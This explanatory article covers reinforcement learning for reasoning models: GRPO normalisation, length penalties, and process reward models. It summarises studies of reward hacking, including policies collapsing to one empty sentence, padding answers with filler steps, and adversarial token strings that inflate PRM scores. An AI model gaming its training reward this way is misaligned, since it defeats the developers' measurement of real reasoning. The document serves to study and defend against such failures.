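# Reward hacking of process reward models and length penalties in reinforcement learning for reasoning models

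## Background: how reasoning models are trained and why extra rewards are added

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate working, often thousands of words long, before it gives a final answer. Developers train such models largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempts questions with known answers, a program scores the attempts, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The basic scheme rewards only a correct final answer. Many developers add a second reward for good intermediate steps or for a short answer, and the model can end up getting this reward without reasoning any better. How easily that happens depends a good deal on how the algorithm calculates updates from the scores.

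### From a marked answer to an update

The model being trained is called the policy. A rollout is one complete answer sampled from the policy, including the reasoning. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it draws each token at random from a probability distribution, so the same question can produce different rollouts.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the best-known recipe. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero on 32 questions per step, with 16 rollouts per question. Each rollout could run to 32,768 tokens at first and 65,536 later. Simple rules determined the reward. For mathematics problems, the policy had to put its answer in a fixed place, such as a box, so that a program could compare it with the known answer. For programming problems, a compiler checked the code against test cases. Rollouts that kept their reasoning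 between the right tags earned a second reward of equal weight. During training, the model's score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

An outcome reward depends only on whether the final answer passes such a check. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual set-up, in which each token counts as one action, every token before the last earns zero, and the entire reward is given at the last token.

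DeepSeek's algorithm for turning marks into updates is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the company introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For one question it samples a group of G rollouts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$ and gives rollout i the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

The advantage measures how much better a rollout did than the others on the same question. Group normalisation computes it by subtracting the group's mean reward from the rollout's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. With a pure outcome reward, every token in a rollout has the same advantage. The update raises the probability of tokens in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers it for tokens in rollouts with a negative one. The change is greater when the advantage is further from zero, but a clipping rule limits how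 much one update can change any token's probability.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the older algorithm that GRPO simplifies, takes its baseline from a second network that learns to predict future reward and is typically about as large as the policy. Both algorithms often include a KL penalty, which grows as the policy's token probabilities move away from those of a reference model, usually an earlier version of the policy. The penalty slows the changes that the reward encourages, and developers set its strength very differently. Its coefficient was 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* and 0.001 for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

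### Two worked examples

Suppose the policy answers a question four times, twice correctly and twice wrongly, and earns rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. The update makes the correct rollouts more likely and the wrong ones less likely, with equal weight. If all four answers were correct, every reward would equal the mean, so every advantage would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from that question. (Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.)

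Now suppose all four answers are correct, with lengths of 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 tokens, and we add a length penalty. A length penalty is any reward term or cut-off that makes longer answers worth less. Here we subtract 0.01 × length/4,000 from each answer's reward, so even the longest answer loses only 0.01 points.

| Length in tokens | Reward | Advantage | Reward with a penalty ten times smaller | Advantage |
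|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.9975 | 1.34 | 0.99975 | 1.34 |
| 2,000 | 0.9950 | 0.45 | 0.99950 | 0.45 |
| 3,000 | 0.9925 | −0.45 | 0.99925 | −0.45 |
| 4,000 | 0.9900 | −1.34 | 0.99900 | −1.34 |

The rewards differ by less than 0.01, but dividing by their standard deviation, about 0.0028, magnifies the differences. The shortest answer gets a stronger push up than a correct answer got in the first example, and the longest answer, which is also correct, gets pushed down harder than a wrong one did. Making the penalty ten times smaller changes nothing, because the deviations and the standard deviation shrink by the same factor.

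*TAP* (2026), a paper on penalising unsafe actions, contains the general version of this result. The squared advantages add up to G in any group whose rewards are not all equal. In the first example the sum is 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4, and in the second it is 1.8 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 1.8 = 4. Since the total is fixed, the rewards affect only how that total is divided among the rollouts. This also limits the effect of a larger penalty. If one rollout breaks a rule and the penalty dominates the spread in rewards, that rollout's advantage settles at $-\sqrt{G-1}$, however harsh the penalty. Some software computes the standard deviation with G − 1 in place of G, which multiplies every advantage by $\sqrt{(G-1)/G}$, or about 0.87 in a group of four, but the argument still holds.

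The cancellation becomes less exact when the reward differences are nearly as small as the constant in the denominator. With a constant of 0.0001, the smaller penalty in the table would give the shortest answer an advantage of 0.99 instead of 1.34. Even 0.99 is about what a correct answer received in the mixed group.

The same penalty has almost no effect in a mixed group. If the two correct answers are 1,000 and 4,000 tokens long and the two wrong ones are 2,000 and 3,000, the advantages are 1.01, 0.99, −1.00 and −1.00. But when every answer in a group has the same outcome, group normalisation scales any remaining reward difference up to full strength. A developer who compares the penalty's size with the reward for a correct answer will reasonably conclude that it is negligible, which is right for mixed groups but badly wrong for tied ones.

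Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026), in *Learning When to Think*, call this the "Normalization-Amplification Problem". They describe it for a reward that shrinks by a fixed factor with every token, and they avoid it by subtracting the mean without the division. Ties among failures have the same effect, so an added term can be a small part of the total reward and still supply nearly all of the advantage. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026), which concerns agents that act over many steps, includes a proof that the weight on an added reward stops mattering when every rollout in a group fails and the added reward dominates the remaining spread.

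If the policy answers a question correctly 90% of the time, 16 independent rollouts will all be correct, and so tie on outcome, about 19% of the time. At 99%, the figure is about 85%. As the policy gets better at its training questions, more of its updates therefore come from whatever distinguishes one correct answer from another.

However, the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dropping the division gives less weight to questions on which only a few rollouts succeed, and those rare successes may be some of the most useful evidence in the batch. With outcome rewards alone, a group whose rollouts all score the same has no difference for the division to amplify. Problems arise when developers add another reward, because it can create differences within such a group, which the division then amplifies.

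### Why developers reward the steps

An outcome reward gives a single score to several thousand tokens, which provides very little information about which of them mattered. If a rollout makes thirty sound steps and an error on the thirty-first, GRPO with an outcome reward lowers the probability of all thirty-one. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) attributes the whole credit assignment problem to this sparsity. The problem is worst on difficult questions. As Yang and colleagues note, the chance of sampling a correct solution falls exponentially with the length of the reasoning chain, so on a hard enough problem no rollout succeeds and the outcome reward provides no learning signal.

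Outcome rewards can also reinforce unsound reasoning that reaches the right answer. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found many such solutions from a small model trained only on outcome rewards. Some contained what they call miracle steps, where the correct result appears without following from the working. They suspected that the model had memorized these answers, so they had it answer without any working. The correct answer was among its 64 leading guesses for 83% of problems with miracle steps, against 63% of problems with other kinds of faulty reasoning. This suggests memorization but doesn't prove it. Whatever the explanation, an outcome reward is the same for a recalled answer as for a derived one, so it reinforces both.

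The proposed remedy is a process reward, which scores the quality of the reasoning, either step by step or for the solution as a whole. *DeepSeekMath* includes a step-by-step version of GRPO, in which a separate model scores every step in every rollout. The algorithm normalises all those scores together, and each token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores for its own step and all later ones. This kind of sum is called the return, the reward that the algorithm credits to a given point in the text.

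### Where the step scores come from

The separate model is a process reward model (PRM), which scores each reasoning step given the question and the steps before it. Developers train it on labeled steps. They get the labels in several ways, and what a label means depends on the method used.

The most direct way to get step labels is to ask people. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had human labellers mark each step of model-written solutions as positive, negative or neutral. The problems came from MATH, a dataset of competition mathematics. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, holds about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions. Because human labelling is expensive, the team favoured solutions that its current best PRM rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer. The PRM must have made a mistake somewhere in each of these. The labels used for training stop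 at the first error, so they add information beyond the mark for the final answer only when a solution is incorrect, by showing where the mistake is.

The PRM is a language model that learns to predict a verdict after the last token of each step. The probability it assigns to "correct" is the step's score, and the product of these probabilities is the solution's score. Lightman and colleagues answered 78.2% of a set of test problems correctly by choosing the highest-scoring of many candidate solutions for each problem. They did not use the PRM to train the model that wrote the solutions, so the result may not carry over to reinforcement learning, where the policy adapts to the PRM's scores.

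Human labels are slow and expensive to collect, so *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) labeled each step automatically, using only the known final answer. A language model completed the solution from that step eight times. The step's "hard" label is 1 if any completion reaches the right answer and 0 otherwise, and its "soft" label is the fraction of completions that do. If three of eight succeed, the hard label is 1 and the soft label is 0.375.

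These labels estimate the chance of eventual success from a given point. This can differ from whether the step is correct, because the model completing the solution may recover from an error or go wrong after a correct step. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) therefore divides PRMs into those whose labels track value and those whose labels track correctness, and notes that a logically correct step doesn't necessarily make the right answer more likely.

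*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues at Alibaba, 2025) compares PRMs trained on human labels, on completion-based labels and on labels from a language model asked to check each step. On ProcessBench, a test of finding the first wrong step in a solution, the PRM trained on human labels scored 56.5 out of 100, compared with 46.5 for language-model labels and 40.1 for completion-based labels. It did so with the smallest training set, 264,000 samples against 860,000 for each of the others.

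When the PRMs instead had to pick the best of eight solutions, the order reversed, with average accuracies of 64.9%, 65.3% and 65.9%. All three scored below a simple majority vote among the eight answers, which reached 66.2%. A one-point spread is weak evidence for any ranking, and a PRM can pick a solution with the right final answer without knowing where the others went wrong. ProcessBench is the better test of whether a PRM can recognise a bad step.

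A rubric judge is a language model that grades a whole solution against written criteria, so it needs no step labels. Mang and colleagues wrote separate criteria for each problem. *AutoRubric* (2025) collects the steps that recur across several correct solutions to a problem, turns them into a checklist, and rewards a new solution by the fraction of the checklist it satisfies. The purpose is to ensure that two rollouts with the same final answer can receive different rewards.

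The second worked example also applies to process scores. Suppose four correct rollouts receive process scores of 0.91, 0.92, 0.93 and 0.94 on top of equal outcome rewards. The scores are evenly spaced, as the lengths were, so the advantages are again −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. These advantages are useful if the second decimal of the score reflects real differences in reasoning. If it is noise, the policy is pushed just as strongly in a random direction. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) gives a similar analysis, in which dividing by the standard deviation helps when rewards are reliable and hurts when they are noisy and close together. In the paper's experiments, removing the division improved results with a learned reward on open-ended writing tasks but made little difference with sparse, noise-free rewards.

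### Why developers charge for length

Length penalties address a more practical problem, the time spent generating unnecessary tokens. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers grew steadily longer during training, although no reward depended on length. Some of that growth was clearly useful, since the longer answers included checking, reconsidering earlier steps and trying alternative approaches. But the same checking that helps with a competition problem is wasted on simple arithmetic, and every token adds to users' waiting time and to computing time during training.

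Kassenaar and colleagues show roughly how much reasoning a model can do without. They started with a small model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's outputs and averaged 4,796 tokens per problem on a 500-problem MATH test set. They then trained it to choose between brief and extended reasoning, with a reward that favoured brevity in the brief modes. The average fell to 2,811 tokens, while accuracy fell only from 79.6% to 78.2%.

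Part of the excess length may come from GRPO itself. The original algorithm divides each rollout's contribution to the update by the rollout's length, so the downward push on each token is a quarter as strong in a wrong answer of 4,000 tokens as in one of 1,000. Kassenaar and colleagues credit this observation to the work behind Dr. GRPO, a variant that removes both this division and the one by the standard deviation. Where this bias causes the excess, a length penalty can shorten answers but doesn't remove the bias.

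### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without improving what it was meant to measure, or while making it worse. Yang and colleagues retell the standard example of a boat-racing game in which a program earned points for collecting items along the course. The program learned to circle one small area, collecting the same items repeatedly, and never finished the race.

The measured reward for a reasoning model is typically a sum, such as the outcome reward plus a multiple of the process reward minus a multiple of the length. True accuracy is the share of fresh questions that the model answers correctly. When the model hacks the reward, the sum keeps rising while true accuracy stalls or falls. Yang and colleagues cite a proof that, in the related setting where a system selects among outputs by an imperfect score, true performance often improves at first and declines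 only as the selection gets more aggressive. An early gain in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a reward is safe to keep optimising.

A policy hacks a length penalty when it gives up correct answers to earn the reward for brevity. Giving shorter answers at the same accuracy is not hacking, because the penalty is meant to shorten answers. Accuracy is itself a proxy for sound reasoning. On AIME 2024, Mang and colleagues reported a 31.2-point gap between the share of their outcome-trained model's answers that were correct and the share that were both correct and soundly reasoned. A process reward could therefore, in principle, improve the reasoning without changing accuracy.

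DeepSeek left learned reward models, including PRMs, out of R1's reasoning training, citing their susceptibility to hacking in large-scale runs and the resources needed to retrain them. It did use learned rewards for general requests such as writing, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of R1's final training stage, because longer training with them seemed to lead to hacking. Most attempts to reproduce R1 also used simple rewards. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) lists 15 such models, of which two added a reward for length and none added one for process.

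## What a process reward model scores and what it misses

A process reward model (PRM) scores each reasoning step from 0 to 1. The score means different things in different PRMs, and the ways a policy trained to raise it can go wrong depend on that meaning.

### From a step to a score

Qwen, Alibaba's language-model team, illustrates its 7-billion-parameter PRM with a word problem about plastic flamingos. Neighbours put 18 pink flamingos on a lawn on Friday. On Saturday they paint a third of them white, and on Sunday they add 18 more pink ones. How many more pink flamingos are there than white ones? The answer is 24, since 30 are pink and 6 are white. The second of the sample solution's four steps calculates that 12 pink flamingos remain but then counts 18, and the solution's final answer is 30.

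To score the solution, a program inserts a special marker after each step and reads the probability of "correct" that the PRM assigns at the marker. The four scores are 1.00, 0.19, 0.98 and 1.00.

The low score is in the right place, but the next two look odd because both steps build on the wrong count. Zhang and colleagues at Alibaba removed every step after the first error from the training data, so the PRM never learned how to score such steps. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) justifies the same convention by arguing that "correct" becomes ambiguous once a solution has gone wrong. Checking whether a solution contains any error therefore requires using its lowest step score, here 0.19.

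### Two meanings of the score

Like the labels it learns from, a PRM's score can track either correctness, meaning that the reasoning so far is free of errors, or value, the chance that the final answer will be right. For a question x, steps $s_1, \dots, s_t$ and a policy π that writes the rest, the chance of success is

$$q_t^{\pi} = \Pr(\text{final answer correct} \mid x, s_1, \dots, s_t, \pi)$$

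The π matters. A strong policy may finish from a given point nine times out of ten and a weak one almost never, so the same text has a different chance of success for each policy. Whether a step contains an error doesn't depend on who continues it. The two quantities can be far apart, as in these invented cases:

| Text so far | Chance of success | Free of errors? |
|---|---|---|
| A sound first step on a problem the policy solves 2% of the time | About 0.02 | Near 1 |
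| A wrong step that the policy usually goes back and corrects | High | Near 0 |
| An opening sentence with no mathematics in it | About the policy's usual success rate | Near 1 |

Qwen's PRM is mostly the error-checking kind. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar et al., 2026), a study of ways to exploit PRMs, uses the lowest step score from Qwen's PRM as the reward for a whole solution. It treats the PRMs from Skywork, a team at the Chinese company Kunlun, as estimating the chance of success, and for these it uses the score of the last step. That interpretation is plausible but not certain, because Skywork describes the scores only as "incremental process rewards", does not explain its labels, and averages the step scores in its own tests.

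### How the labels go wrong

Hard labels count a step as correct if any completion from it reaches the known answer, so they depend on the completing model's chance of success and can misjudge the step itself. Suppose the model recovers from a certain wrong step 30% of the time. With eight completions, at least one succeeds with probability $1 - 0.7^8$, or 94%, so the wrong step almost always gets a "correct" label. If a sound step on a hard problem leads to the right answer only 5% of the time, all eight completions fail with probability $0.95^8$, or 66%, so the sound step usually gets a "wrong" label.

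Sampling more completions doesn't solve this. With 64 completions, the sound step gets the wrong label only 4% of the time, but a faulty step with the same 5% chance per completion of reaching the right answer gets a "correct" label 96% of the time.

*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared such labels with the human ones in PRM800K. Across seven completing models, the two sets of labels agreed on only 61% to 67% of steps. Bigger models did not agree more often. A 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model agreed with the human labellers on 66% of steps, and a 32-billion-parameter general model on 63%.

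A PRM trained on these labels reproduces their mistakes. In one solution from the same paper, the PRM gave 88.9 out of 100 to a step that treats 481 as prime, although 481 is 13 × 37. In another, it gave 40.3 to a step that correctly converts 212 in base 3 to 23. The team then used a language model to discard completions that reached the right answer only by correcting the step being labeled. A PRM trained on the cleaned labels gave the false claim about 481 a 42.6 and the correct conversion a 90.6.

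Whether the first error in a solution is placed too early or too late depends on the completing model. In *SCAN*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) had several models locate the first error in solutions where human annotators had already marked it. A model tended to place the error too early on questions it rarely solved, because it failed even from sound steps. A strong mathematics model placed the error too late mostly on questions it usually solved, because it could repair the first mistake and failed only when more had accumulated.

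Researchers disagree about how to label a step from which only one or two completions succeed. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) argues that such steps are mostly wrong, with completions that succeed by luck, and that labelling them correct harms training. Zhang and colleagues tried requiring more successes before labelling a step correct, and their PRMs got worse with each increase. Both findings could be right, because a stricter threshold excludes wrong steps that succeed by luck but also rejects sound steps on hard problems. Which effect is larger depends on how hard the problems are for the model that generates the completions.

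To train Qwen's released PRM, Zhang and colleagues kept a solution only if the first error found using the completions was at the same step as the one found by a separate language-model judge. This filter cut the data from 3 million samples to 1.5 million. The resulting PRM scores 73.5 on ProcessBench, against 42.1 for Skywork's 7B model and 36.4 for its 1.5B model.

The gap is wider on solutions that reach the right answer through a faulty step. Among 259 such solutions to olympiad-level problems, Qwen's 7B PRM found the error in 56.0% and Skywork's 7B PRM in 13.1%. Skywork's PRM also gave its lowest score to the final step in more than 40% of the solutions Zhang and colleagues examined. It seems to score solutions largely by their final answer, roughly as expected of a PRM that estimates the chance of success.

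### Edits that keep or break the logic

Tiwari and colleagues first tested the two 7B PRMs without training anything against them. They had GPT-4o edit solutions from ProcessBench in eight ways. Four edits changed the wording but kept the reasoning. The other four either broke the reasoning or separated it from its question. In the number edit, for example, a man who walks 3 miles to work now walks 8, but the solution still uses 3. In the false-assumption edit, GPT-4o inserted an unfounded claim into a step, such as that two numbers are both greater than 20. GPT-4o then filtered out failed edits in a second check, and the team manually inspected pairs with large score changes.

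| Edit | Qwen-7B: average change (standard deviation) | Skywork-7B: average change (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrased | −0.01 (0.03) | −0.02 (0.05) |
| More words | −0.01 (0.02) | −0.03 (0.06) |
| Fewer words | −0.01 (0.02) | −0.04 (0.07) |
| Reordered within a step | −0.03 (0.08) | −0.02 (0.05) |
| Different question | −0.32 (0.35) | −0.20 (0.25) |
| Numbers in the question changed | −0.85 (0.25) | −0.45 (0.30) |
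| False assumption added | −0.78 (0.35) | −0.15 (0.30) |
| Question removed | −0.07 (0.15) | −0.20 (0.25) |

Rewording barely changed either PRM's scores, but breaks in the logic changed them by very different amounts. Tiwari and colleagues call this a "fluency-logic dissociation".

The result for swapped questions is unreliable because the paper contradicts itself. Its main text says Skywork's PRM reliably marks down a solution paired with the wrong question, with most changes near −0.8, while Qwen's largely fails to. The appendix averages shown above indicate the opposite. Skywork's average change is −0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.25, so at most 15% of the solutions can have lost 0.8 or more, which rules out the main text's description. The paper is also inconsistent about false assumptions. A figure caption says Qwen's PRM misses them, but its score fell by 0.78 on average. The main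 text fits that average better, since it reports that many scores fell by a full point while a substantial group hardly changed.

Some of the small drops may not be failures. If Skywork's PRM estimates the chance of success, an unfounded assumption that the rest of the solution never uses should lower the score only slightly. Removing the question doesn't introduce an error into any step, so an error-checking PRM shouldn't lower its score much. A solution that starts at 0.2 can lose at most 0.2, so the average changes also depend on the starting scores, which the table of changes leaves out.

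### Searching for text that the PRM overrates

The second experiment was a deliberate attack. Tiwari and colleagues searched for a string of tokens e that would raise the PRM's score R on flawed solutions, wherever the flaw was. Over a batch B of questions q with flawed solutions τ, the search maximised

$$\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{(q,\tau)\in B} R(q, \tau \oplus e) \;-\; \lambda\,\Omega(e)$$

where ⊕ means that the string joins the solution. The search starts with a probability distribution over the whole vocabulary at each position of the string, and it uses the PRM's own gradients to shift those distributions towards a higher score. Ω is their entropy, a measure of how spread out they are. Its weight λ grows during the search, which forces each position to settle on a single real token.

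The team optimised each string on eight flawed solutions to AIME 2024 problems and then tried it on eight solutions to AIME 2025 problems. With 100 tokens, the average scores changed as follows:

| PRM | AIME 2024, without and with the string | AIME 2025, without and with the string |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-1.5B | 0.237 → 0.954 | 0.305 → 0.924 |
| Skywork-7B | 0.287 → 0.346 | 0.320 → 0.377 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.658 → 0.437 | 0.287 → 0.245 |

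Skywork's small PRM failed badly, giving high scores to strings found by a search. The strings were mostly formatting tokens and words like "Therefore" and "Thus", and they worked nearly as well on problems not used in the search. Scores also stayed high after small changes to the strings. The region of high scores around the 100-token string was 2.2 times as large as the one around random tokens.

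The attack on Qwen's PRM failed. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that using the lowest step score as the reward protected it, because a string that raises one step's score may lower another's. That explanation is untested. Skywork's 7B PRM also held up fairly well, although its reward is the last step's score, and the string went after the solution for Skywork's PRMs but before it for Qwen's. The search also left Qwen's scores lower than they were with no string, even on the solutions used to optimise the string, so a better search might still succeed. Qwen's PRM also gave the eight flawed AIME 2024 solutions an average score of 0.658 before any attack, which is a little worrying.

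A policy in reinforcement learning has no access to the PRM's gradients, so it can find high-scoring text only by sampling it. It is unlikely to sample a particular string of 100 tokens.

### Training a policy on PRM scores alone

The third experiment therefore used ordinary reinforcement learning. Tiwari and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on problems from AIME 2024. They used the PRM score as the only reward and measured accuracy separately.

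With Skywork's 1.5B PRM, the reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3% to 4%. The policy wrote elaborate but wrong solutions. With Qwen's PRM, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had stopped doing mathematics and answered every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

Qwen's PRM scored that sentence correctly, since it contains no error. But a reward for the absence of errors gives a policy no incentive to attempt the problem, and any attempt risks a mistake. GRPO then makes the collapse hard to escape, because once every rollout in a group is the same sentence, the rewards are equal and the PRM's scores no longer change the policy. A reward for the chance of success would be less vulnerable to this trick, at least if the PRM were accurate, because an empty opening doesn't make a correct answer more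 likely.

To find out what the policy had learned from Skywork's PRM, the team ran a rephrasing test on problems from AIME 2025, which the policy had not trained on:

1. The untrained policy's solutions received an average score of 0.246.
2. The trained policy's solutions received 0.641, a gain of 0.395.
3. The team rephrased the trained policy's solutions while keeping their mathematical content, and the average fell to 0.472.

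The drop of 0.169 must come from wording, since the rephrasing was meant to change nothing else. Dividing it by the total gain gives

$$\frac{0.641 - 0.472}{0.641 - 0.246} = \frac{0.169}{0.395} \approx 43\%$$

which is the share of the gain that Tiwari and colleagues attribute to style.

The other 57% of the gain survives rephrasing, but that doesn't show better reasoning, because extra steps, a more impressive structure or a long and wrong derivation would survive it too. Accuracy was close to zero, so there's little sign that any of the gain came from solving problems better. The 43% also lacks a control, because the team did not report scores for rephrased solutions from the untrained policy. If rephrasing lowered those solutions' scores by 0.02, as it did on average with Skywork's 7B PRM in the first experiment, the share due to style would be about 38%.

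### How far the training result carries

The policy could hardly solve these problems before training. In Skywork's measurements, even Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model more than four times as large, solved only 13.3% of AIME 2024, or 4 problems out of 30. An accuracy of 3% to 4% corresponds to about one problem. This set-up is highly favourable to reward hacking because, when nearly every rollout is wrong, the PRM mostly ranks wrong answers against each other, and group normalisation scales up the differences in their scores.

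Tiwari and colleagues also don't report training the same policy on the same problems with checked answers. That run might have stalled near 4% too, so the low accuracy is weak evidence about how a stronger policy would do with the same PRM. The collapse into a single sentence is better evidence because it depends much less on the policy's ability. A strong policy could find that sentence just as easily, although it would also have more good solutions that could earn reward instead.

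Training on PRM scores alone does not always end in collapse. Cheng, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a stronger policy than the one Tiwari and colleagues used, on PRM scores alone with a method they call PURE. Its scores on five benchmarks average 48.3, the same as when they trained it only on checked answers. (Their table gives 49.3 for the PRM run, but the five scores in that row average 48.3.) The comparison with Tiwari and colleagues can't isolate the effect of the policy's strength, because the training method and benchmarks also differ.

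### Is a PRM a fluency detector?

Tiwari and colleagues conclude that current PRMs function as "fluency detectors" rather than as verifiers of reasoning. Some evidence supports this description of Skywork's 1.5B PRM. Strings of connecting words raised its scores on flawed solutions, and rephrasing removed much of the policy's gains.

But their first experiment is strong evidence against the label as a general description. It changed the numbers in the question but not the solution, which was therefore exactly as fluent as before. Qwen's PRM still lowered its score by 0.85 on average, and Skywork's 7B PRM by 0.45, so neither can be scoring fluency alone.

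Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) give a description that fits better in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*. Across several reward models, they found that removing the question hardly changed the scores, whereas altering numbers or disrupting the order of the reasoning changed them a lot. They concluded that the models mainly check whether a text is coherent. This would explain why the score from Qwen's PRM changed a lot when the question had the wrong numbers but hardly at all when the question was missing, since a missing question leaves nothing for the solution to contradict. It doesn't obviously explain why a different question lowered the score less than changed numbers did. Perhaps the PRM compares quantities that appear in both the question and the solution, and there are few of these when the topics differ.

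Consistency is part of correctness, so a PRM that detects it is useful. But consistency is not sufficient, because the empty opening sentence is consistent with any question.

### Scores on unfamiliar text

The results of the first and third experiments seem to conflict. Rephrasing ordinary solutions changed the scores of Skywork's 7B PRM by 0.02 on average, while rephrasing the trained policy's solutions changed those of the 1.5B PRM by 0.17. The difference in model size may account for part of this. Training had also probably moved the policy towards text on which the PRM's scores depended heavily on wording. Pan and colleagues point out that a policy in training produces text increasingly unlike the reward model's training data, so the reward model has to extrapolate. A test on ordinary solutions is weak evidence of how it will do so.

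For PRMs that estimate the chance of success, Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, split the error into two parts. Let r be the PRM's score, $\pi_1$ the policy that completed the solutions for the training labels, and $\pi_2$ the policy that the PRM now scores. Then

$$r - q^{\pi_2} = (r - q^{\pi_1}) + (q^{\pi_1} - q^{\pi_2})$$

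The first bracket is the PRM's error in predicting the success of the policy it learned from, and the second is the difference between the two policies. The team measured both on problems that combine text and images. With the original policy, the errors centred on zero for familiar kinds of problem and were much larger on a geometry dataset left out of training. With a weaker policy, the scores were too high on average, and more so on unfamiliar problems. Reinforcement learning changes $\pi_2$ with every update, so a PRM that fits the policy at the start of a run may not fit it later.

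Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, found the same optimism in mathematical text. They compared PRM scores for partial solutions with how often a policy went on to finish them correctly. The scores were most clearly too high for weak policies and for problems from AIME 2024 and 2025, and some partial solutions with almost no chance of success scored near 1. However, one of the PRMs they tested was Qwen's, which checks for errors, and the score of such a PRM will look optimistic on a hard problem when someone reads it as a chance of success.

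If a PRM overrates every rollout on a question by 0.3, GRPO removes the error when it subtracts the group's mean. Errors that differ between rollouts on the same question do harm training, especially when they depend on something the policy can control, such as its wording or how much mathematics it attempts.

Length is another such feature. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (2025) gives a theoretical argument, with supporting experiments, that a PRM's risk of error grows with the length of the reasoning. For example, a PRM that judges each step correctly 99% of the time, with independent mistakes, would get every step right in 90% of ten-step solutions but only 37% of hundred-step ones. When the reward is the lowest step score, wrongly giving one step a low score is enough to give a sound solution a low reward, and this becomes more likely as the solution gets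 longer.

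## How step scores are added up, and how that invites padding or empty answers

Developers must choose a rule for turning a PRM's step scores into a return before the scores can train a policy. With the same PRM, one rule can lead the policy to pad its answers and another can lead it to write almost nothing.

Consider three answers to the same question. One has five useful steps, each with a score of 0.95. Another has the same five steps followed by 95 filler steps such as "Step done.", each with a score of 0.15. The last is just "Thank you", which also scores 0.95 because it contains no error. Leaving out any reward for a correct result, the answers earn:

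| Rule | Five useful steps | The same plus 95 filler steps | "Thank you" alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 4.75 | 19.00 | 0.95 |
| Sum, minus 0.1 per step | 4.25 | 9.00 | 0.85 |
| Mean | 0.95 | 0.19 | 0.95 |
| Maximum | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Minimum | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.95 |
| Clip, with a threshold of 0.9 | 0 | −71.25 | 0 |
| Delta | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |

Clip and Delta are two corrections to the sum, explained below. The PRM correctly gives the filler low scores, but under the sum the padded answer still earns four times the reward of the clean one. The mean, the minimum and Clip remove the reward for this filler, but under all three, "Thank you" gets the same reward as the full solution.

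Any such rule loses information. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the general point that training treats answers identically if their combined rewards are equal, even when their individual scores are very different.

### Why a sum rewards filler

When step scores are summed, each additional step adds its score to the return. As long as that score is positive, the policy gets a higher return by writing another step than by stopping.

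Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) gave an early diagnosis of this problem in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct with PPO on mathematics questions, using a PRM of the same size. The PRM's labels came from completions, as in *Math-Shepherd*. A correct final answer earned 5 points, and each step earned its PRM score. At 0.15 points each, 34 filler steps would earn 5.1 points, more than the 5 points for a correct answer.

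The policy soon produced many short, empty steps. On a problem about finding the tenth term of the sequence 1, 3, 9, 15, 25, 35, it wrote headings such as "Understand pattern" and "Find known numbers", which scored between 0.93 and 0.98, but never worked anything out. Later steps were a single word, such as "ready" or "nothing", or an emoji, and scored between 0.12 and 0.20. The return was 146.42. No step can score above 1 and a correct answer adds only 5, so the response must have had more than 140 steps.

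The untrained model scored 24.90% on the MATH test set. The policy trained on outcome reward alone reached 30.58%. With the PRM scores added, accuracy was 11.16% after one pass through the training questions and got worse later.

A per-step penalty stops padding only if it exceeds the score of the filler. In the table, a penalty of 0.1 still leaves each filler step with a net gain of 0.05. A penalty of 0.2 would stop that filler but not the empty headings that scored 0.98, and a penalty high enough to stop those would also remove the gain from useful steps.

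Gao and colleagues tested this by padding a solution to a word problem about baseball cards with nonsense steps at the end, repeats of a middle step, or repeats of the final sentence. Even with a length penalty on each step, all three kinds of padding could earn more than the original solution. Dividing the scores by the number of steps also favoured repeating the final sentence once there were enough copies, presumably because "The answer is: 110" scored better than the average step.

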